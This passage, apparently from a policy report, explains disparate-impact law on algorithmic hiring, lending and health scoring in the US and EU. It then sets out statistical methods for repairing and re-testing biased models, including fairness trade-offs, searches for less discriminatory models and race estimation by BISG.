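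### State enforcement and the Earnest settlement

States have their own discrimination laws, which federal agencies can't repeal. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. Trump's order had told the US Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules.

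California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025, including those with an unjustified disparate impact. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to measure disparities they might otherwise avoid measuring.

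An amendment to Illinois law, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of systems used for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the legislature postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, which starts in January 2027, relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review. These can help someone correct a mistake in their file, but an explanation given to one person doesn't show whether there is a gap between groups.

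Massachusetts has applied disparate impact to a lender's model. In July 2025 Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Attorney General Andrea Campbell under state consumer law and the federal credit statute. Its model scored applicants partly by the average default rate at their college. Campbell's office alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects.

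The college default rate resembles the school input used by the earlier hypothetical lender, because it assigns applicants an average from which they may differ greatly. The rate may help predict repayment, but under the three-step test Earnest would also have had to justify using it and answer any claim that individual financial records could predict repayment with a smaller gap. The company settled, so no court decided either point. The settlement required it to set up written policies and regular fair-lending tests for its models. Massachusetts could still bring a similar case under its own law, even though the CFPB has changed its rule.

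### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of this software must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. A 2026 amendment delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date also applies to software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. For AI in medical devices that need outside certification, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Retail delivery is not on the high-risk list.

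The postponement doesn't suspend older European discrimination law. A directive from 2000 bars neutral practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. It covers jobs, health care, and goods and services available to the public. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice applied it to an electricity company in Bulgaria that had installed meters below two metres in other districts but six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them. A resident of a neighbourhood without fast delivery would have a more promising claim under this directive than under US federal law.

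### The argument over disparate impact

Trump's order says disparate-impact liability "mandates, rather than proscribes, discrimination", as SHRM's *New Executive Order Seeks to Limit Disparate-Impact Liability* reports. HUD (2026) sets out the reasoning in its August proposal, arguing that an organisation can be liable for a gap it neither intended nor knew about. To avoid liability, HUD argues, the organisation has to study results by race and may then change its decisions to balance them. HUD concludes that the law "seems to both forbid and require the same conduct". It also objects that the racial categories used to measure gaps are arbitrary.

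On this view, race-blind software with a genuine business purpose is lawful however large a gap it produces. The gap matters only as possible evidence that someone intended it. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS civil rights office, said the department would not pressure hospitals and others to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

Supporters of disparate impact reply that neutral choices can do serious harm. An essay published by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health-policy foundation, says Congress understood that the design of federal programmes, "even if racially neutral, might carry serious, adverse consequences in practice". Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* describes disparate-impact claims as "one of the few remaining avenues to address structural barriers" to stable housing. Supporters believe a program that leaves out race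 can still be unlawful, and that its owner should have to justify a substantial gap and consider a better alternative.

HUD's objection is most persuasive when an employer has a useful test but can't predict whether a court will accept it. Defending the test could take years and require expensive experts, so the employer might quietly hire by race to bring its ratio above 0.8. The three-step test doesn't require this, since it allows a gap that the employer can justify, but the time and expense of proving the justification make hiring by race tempting.

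The objection applies much less to the medical score. Changing the score to predict illness instead of cost would not treat any patient differently because of race, and it would also help very sick white patients with low past costs. The developers needed racial data to discover the problem but not to select patients.

A law that covers only intent is also weak when applied to software, because a model has no motives and its developers may never have thought about race. A company could keep using a badly chosen prediction target for years, and its failure to test for a racial gap would make intent harder to prove.

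### When a correction uses race

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race or to set different cut-offs for different racial groups, so an employer that finds a gap can't add points to Black applicants' scores. If the employer instead discards the results because of their racial pattern, that can be disparate treatment.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion. It held that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable. A low impact ratio is not enough, because the test might be justifiable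 and there might be no better alternative.

The Court distinguished this from designing a fair test before anyone takes it. Suppose an employer is choosing between two race-blind models that predict job performance equally well, with impact ratios of 0.70 and 0.90. Choosing the second before accepting applications is much safer legally than using the first, seeing who passes and then switching. At that point, nobody has earned a place under the first model, and the second applies the same rule to everyone. A critic could still argue that the employer chose the second model for a racial reason, and the argument would be stronger if that model predicted performance less well.

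The EEOC has rescinded its 1979 guidelines on when an employer could voluntarily use race-conscious measures to address past discrimination or an imbalance in its workforce. Employers can therefore no longer defend such measures by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to the law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

Credit law contains an exception for *special purpose credit programmes*, which serve groups that have had difficulty getting loans. The statute lets governments, non-profit organisations and financial companies create them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Statement Condemning Federal Rollback of Special Purpose Credit Programs*). But the CFPB's 2026 rule prohibits or restricts choosing their customers by race, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. A lender that relied on the older rules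 to offer loans only to Black borrowers would now be taking a serious legal risk.

In health care, HHS has removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they served inadequately. A hospital that reserved places in a care programme for Black patients could therefore face a claim of intentional discrimination. A hospital that ranked all patients by illness instead of cost would have a much stronger defence, even if an audit for racial bias had prompted the change, because it would apply the same medical standard to every patient.

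## Repairing a system and checking the repair

Changing what the medical score was trained to predict reduced its bias by 84 percent in the maker's test, because the original target had caused the bias. Bias with other causes needs different repairs, and each kind of repair can fail differently.

| Repair | Cause it suits | Main cost | When it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
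| Change the target | The target measures the wrong thing | Worse prediction of the old target | The new record has a similar bias | Another measure, such as blood tests, still shows a gap |
| Improve the data | Inputs are less accurate for one group | Collecting and checking records | The groups' circumstances also differ | Accuracy evens out but the selection gap remains |
| Remove or limit an input | An input carries race indirectly | Accuracy | Other inputs take its place | The retrained model has nearly the same gap |
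| Search for a fairer model | Chance differences between equally good models | Computing and staff time | The gap was small only by luck | The gap grows on new data |
| Change the cut-off | Many people in one group just miss it | More places, or more unpaid loans | The ranking itself is wrong | People in greater need still rank too low |
| Change the rule of use | A service rule or staff habits | Serving less profitable customers | Staff apply the new rule unevenly | People with equal scores still get different service |
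| Withdraw the system | No repair works | Speed and consistency | People make the same biased decisions | The gap remains without the software |

### What the repairs can achieve

Better data can make a model more accurate for a disadvantaged group without greatly changing who gets a loan. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) compares a traditional model based on credit files with a machine-learning model that also used bank-account records. In the table, accuracy is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The approval rates assume the lender approves applicants with a predicted default risk of up to 3 percent.

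| | Black and Hispanic | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, traditional model | 84.6% | 87.0% | 2.4 points |
| Accuracy, new model | 87.4% | 88.6% | 1.2 points |
| Approved, traditional model | 56.7% | 69.0% | 12.3 points |
| Approved, new model | 60.7% | 71.9% | 11.2 points |

The racial gap in accuracy halved, but the gap in approvals shrank by only about a tenth because white applicants also gained. The sample included few people with little or no credit history, who would probably benefit most from the use of bank records, so the effect on all applicants could be larger.

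In the same study, if the lender using the new model accepts a default risk of up to 7 percent instead of 3, the gap in approvals falls from 11.2 percentage points to about 7.5. But the share of eventual defaulters who get a loan rises from 11.8 to 27.4 percent, which costs the lender money and leaves more borrowers with debts they can't repay. A hospital with a fixed number of places can't loosen its cut-off without paying for more nurses.

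Removing an input is easy to try but often disappointing. RMA's *How to Identify Less Discriminatory Lending Alternatives and Why the Search Matters* gives the example of annual income. Dropping it might greatly reduce a racial gap, but the model would be much worse at predicting who will repay. A lender can instead limit an input, for instance by ignoring differences in income above a certain level, and measure how the gap and the accuracy change.

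Inspecting inputs one by one can also miss a proxy formed by several inputs together. The online lender Upstart, whose model uses information such as education, agreed to let an independent monitor test it. According to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021), the monitor's review of the inputs had inherent limits and could not rule out that some of them combined to act as a proxy for race.

A change in the rule of use can take effect quickly, as Amazon's promise to cover whole cities showed. But a company could add a neighbourhood to its delivery map and still deliver there late, so an assessor needs to check delivery times as well as the map.

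Withdrawing a system removes the software's bias, but the people who take over its decisions may also be biased, so an employer that returns to reading résumés by hand should keep measuring selection rates.

### Which equality to restore

A repair that equalises one measure can leave another unequal. Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant as high or low risk, and the lender refuses everyone scored as high risk. In both groups below, 60 percent of high-risk applicants and 20 percent of low-risk applicants would default, so the score is calibrated.

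| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, refused | 25 people, of whom 15 would default | 75 people, of whom 45 would default |
| Low score, approved | 75 people, of whom 15 would default | 25 people, of whom 5 would default |
| Would default, overall | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Would repay, but refused | 10 of 70, or 14% | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| Would default, but approved | 15 of 30, or 50% | 5 of 50, or 10% |

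A reliable borrower in Group B is four times as likely to be turned away as one in Group A, although a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups. This happens because more people in Group B have high scores, and the lender refuses all of them, including the 40 percent who would repay.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. For any group,

share of good payers refused = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × share of defaulters refused

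where p is the group's default rate and v is the share of refused people who would really have defaulted. For Group A this gives 0.3 ÷ 0.7 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.5, or 14 percent. For Group B it gives 0.5 ÷ 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.9, or 60 percent. If v is the same in both groups and p is not, the two error rates can't both be equal, unless every refusal is correct or the lender refuses no defaulters at all.

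Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. A calibrated score can have the same average for good payers in both groups and also the same average for defaulters in both groups only if the groups have equal default rates or the score predicts perfectly. In the example, the average predicted risk of good payers is 26 percent in Group A and 44 percent in Group B.

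Moving the cut-off changes the error rates but can't fix a badly calibrated score. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration is a property of the scores and doesn't depend on any later decision. Separate cut-offs for each group could bring the error rates closer together, but in the United States a lender that set them by race would be treating applicants differently because of race.

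An assessor has to choose which kind of equality matters most, based on what the service is for and who suffers from its mistakes. A care programme is meant for the sickest patients, so people with the same score should be equally ill. A mortgage lender that bears no default risk should charge borrowers with the same risk the same price. In loan decisions, the most serious mistake for an applicant is being refused a loan they would have repaid.

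Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue that fair-lending practice has focused too narrowly on approval rates and prices and neglected how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. In Zhao and Cochran's results, the new model made predictions for Black and Hispanic applicants considerably more accurate but did little to narrow the gap in approvals, which was still 11 points. An assessor who looked at only one of these measures could miss either the improvement or the remaining gap. The assessor should choose the main measure before the repair begins and report the others beside it.

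### Searching for a fairer model

A program that trains a model may pick its training examples at random or begin from random settings, so two runs on the same data can produce models that are equally accurate overall but select different people. A developer can use this variation to look for a less discriminatory model.

Lenders started this work early. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that US financial institutions have had a legal duty not to discriminate in credit for nearly 50 years, and have used algorithms for most of that time. According to LexBlog, CFPB examiners found that scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants at some credit-card lenders, and told those lenders to search for alternatives.

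In a typical search, the lender trains many models and measures each one's accuracy and racial gap on data it did not use for training. Suppose it gets these four.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0% | 14 points |
| B | 84.8% | 9 points |
| C | 84.6% | 16 points |
| D | 81.0% | 5 points |

On a graph of accuracy against the gap, Models A, B and D form the *frontier*, because no other model beats any of them on both measures. Model C is worse than A on both, so there is no reason to use it. If the lender needs an accuracy of at least 84.5 percent, it should choose B, which has a gap 5 points smaller than A's and is almost as accurate.

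The developer can also vary the inputs, the settings and the type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, argues that developers too often search within a single model type and overlook the gains from choosing another. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for simple linear models that finds the least discriminatory model or shows that no better one exists.

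#### How much a search can gain

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues retrained standard models thousands of times on public data about incomes, jobs and mortgages. Within one type of model, the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. The 20 points are the difference between the models with the largest and smallest gaps, so a lender that starts with a typical model would narrow its gap by much less.

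Critics of such searches object that they could go on for ever, because the next model might always be a little fairer. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. The expected gain from one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement can't exceed the whole remaining gap, so

largest plausible gain = smallest gap so far × q

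q = 1 − ((t − 1) ÷ α + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

where t is the number of models trained and α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 100 models and an α of 5 percent, q is 7.4 percent. If the smallest gap so far is 8 points, the next model should on average reduce it by no more than 0.6 points. The developer can stop when this figure is too small to justify the cost of another model, and can show the calculation to a court.

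The limit is cautious. In the experiments, the gains became tiny sooner, and after about 60 models each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Computing for about four million small models cost only about $165. But Hays and colleagues trained on samples of 3,000 people, and lenders often have data on hundreds of thousands or millions. Models trained on that much data probably differ less from one another and cost more to train, so a real lender might gain less.

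A rejected applicant who wants to prove in court that a fairer model exists usually can't train one, because the company has the data and the computers. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training as few as seven small models to estimate the frontier between accuracy and fairness, then extrapolating to the size of the company's model. If the company's model lies far from the estimated frontier, the company could probably have trained a fairer one. The applicant would need a small sample of the training data and some facts about the model's size. The researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data.

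#### Whether the gain lasts

When a developer picks the best of 100 models, that model's result will partly reflect luck. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) therefore chose the model with the smallest gap on one set of data and measured its gap again on another. The improvement held on a large income dataset. For one type of model, the gap on the new data was about 1 point smaller than the average for the 100 candidates, with no loss of performance, and for another type it was 4.5 points smaller. On a small German credit dataset, they found no reliable improvement.

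Even in the successful search that gained 1 point, the chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on new data only 37 percent of the time. A company acting in good faith may thus reject a model that later proves fairer than the one it kept.

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, show how misleading it can be to choose a model based on a single test. Using Boston mortgage data, they trained four types of model to reduce the gap in approvals between men and women. Over ten random divisions of the data, logistic regression had the largest average gap, about 20 points. But on one division its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four, so a developer who reported only that result could have presented the worst type as the best. In another test, a model with a gap of 8.7 points in one part of Boston had a gap of 30.6 points in a different part. These gaps are between men and women,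 but gaps between racial groups can vary in the same way.

Choosing between two equally accurate models also harms some individuals arbitrarily, because the chosen model refuses people whom the other would have approved. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) treats this arbitrariness as a concern alongside the search for less discriminatory models. The concern applies to any model a company chooses, including the first one it trained, so it is a poor reason to keep a model with a larger racial gap.

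#### The dispute at Upstart

The law firm Relman Colfax led Upstart's monitoring from 2020 to 2024. The firm's third report, in September 2022, identified an alternative that would probably have been viable, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished. The firm could therefore only recommend applying the same tests to the current model and later ones.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected a less discriminatory model the monitor proposed, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*. The company said the model would unacceptably reduce accuracy. It offered its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate, and the parties reached an impasse.

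The monitor, Relman Colfax, and the lender disagreed about what counts as equal performance. The monitor's final report, quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, called the issue "critical" and objected to the assumption that an alternative must perform exactly as well as the existing model. Relman Colfax recommended taking into account the uncertainty in how any model will perform. If a lender measures an accuracy of 85.0 percent on 10,000 loans, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, so an alternative that scores 84.8 percent may do just as well with future borrowers. A lender that insists on an exact match could reject almost every fairer model because of random differences, but if it ignores all small losses, it could accept a model that is actually less accurate. The lender should decide how large a measured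 loss is acceptable before it sees the alternative models.

### Human review as a safeguard

Some organisations keep a biased system and rely on people to catch its mistakes. The evidence that this works is mixed. Neither the participants in Wilson and colleagues' 2025 hiring experiment nor the hospital's doctors corrected much of the bias.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found a larger benefit in a study of gender bias among recruiters. On the study's fairness ratio, where higher is better, the software's recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone and about 0.8 after recruiters reviewed them. Searches that recruiters made by hand after seeing the recommendations were fairer still, but searches made without them were less fair. The review reduced the gap without removing it, and a study of gender can't show whether recruiters would correct racial bias equally well.

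Reviewers can help only people whose files they see, so an employer should give them some randomly chosen applications from below the cut-off. If the racial gap is the same before and after review, the safeguard isn't working.

### Monitoring when nobody has recorded race

Hospitals and mortgage lenders often know people's race, but many other companies don't. The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates race from a person's surname and address using census figures:

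P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to a given racial group. P(place | race) is the share of that group's members who live in the place. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst multiplies the two figures for each group and then scales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

Suppose that people with a certain surname are equally likely to be Black or white, and that one of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.03 percent of all Black people and 0.01 percent of all white people. A Black person is therefore three times as likely as a white person to live there. Multiplying the even odds from the surname by three gives odds of 3 to 1 that the person is Black, or a 75 percent chance.

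The method assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Greengard and Gelman (2023) found in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* that when this assumption fails, the errors within a subpopulation consistently go in one direction, so a larger sample doesn't remove them. Their version adds voter records showing where people with each surname live. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains that census data cause further errors, because the census often undercounts minority groups and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

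According to *STRATA* (2025), the method's overall accuracy is often in the low-to-mid 80 percent range. It often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. These people may also be more likely to get loans, so the errors can distort the measured gap in approvals. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which such errors biased that gap by up to 43 percent.

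The errors usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender really approves 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. Half of the applicants have surnames that imply a 75 percent chance of being Black, and the other half have surnames that imply a 25 percent chance. The lender approves 65 percent of people in the first half and 75 percent in the second. If the analyst weights each person by these chances, the estimated approval rates are 67.5 percent for Black applicants and 72.5 percent for white applicants, so the 20-point gap looks like 5 points.

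In this simple case, the analyst can recover the true rates. If b and w are the percentages of Black and white applicants approved, then 0.75b + 0.25w = 65 and 0.25b + 0.75w = 75, which gives b = 60 and w = 80. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) develops a correction that also uses differences between surnames. It assumes that a surname doesn't affect the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded respects. This assumption would fail if loan officers reacted to applicants' surnames. In a test on North Carolina voters, whose race was on record, the correction reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent.

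Estimated race is more useful for following a gap over time than for checking it against a fixed limit. In the example, if the true gap fell from 20 points to 10, the uncorrected estimate would also halve, from 5 to 2.5. But a company that had promised to keep the gap below 5 points would seem to have kept its promise even though the true gap was 10. Asking customers to volunteer their race, and storing the answers where the model can't use them, would give a better check if enough people answered.

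### The minimum re-test

After a repair, the assessor should repeat the original measurement, because a company that has tried several measures can usually find one that improved. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run.

The assessor should test the repaired model on people whose data the developers did not use to train or choose it, and should also run the old model on the same people. Suppose the racial gap was 12 points before the repair and is 7 points after it. If the old model produces a gap of 8 points among the new applicants, 4 points of the improvement came from a change in who applied and only 1 point came from the repair.

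The sample must be large enough to detect the change. With 100 people in each group and selection rates near 50 percent, the margin of error on the gap between the groups' rates is about 14 percentage points. With 2,500 in each group, it is under 3 points.

The company should set the test date in advance, so that it can't choose a month when the results look favourable. It should test again after every update, because a new version can undo a repair. Software based on language models can change even without a planned update. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested 39 combinations of a résumé-screening model and a type of job, and found that ratings differed significantly between runs in 13 of them. One model's average rating of the same résumé fell by 9.1 points.

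A settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements required Meta to build software that compares the audience an advertiser chose with the people who saw the advertisement, by sex and by estimated race, and then adjusts delivery. National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* reports that Meta had until the end of 2023 to reduce the difference to 10 percent or less for 81 percent of the measured advertisements by race, and for 91.7 percent by sex. A court oversaw the agreement until June 2026. The numerical targets and the deadline made it possible to check whether Meta had complied, although such targets leave room for large differences in the remaining advertisements.

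The company should publish the result even if the repair failed. The report should give the number of people in each group, the selection rates or prices, the margin of error and the version of the system, so that others can repeat the test.
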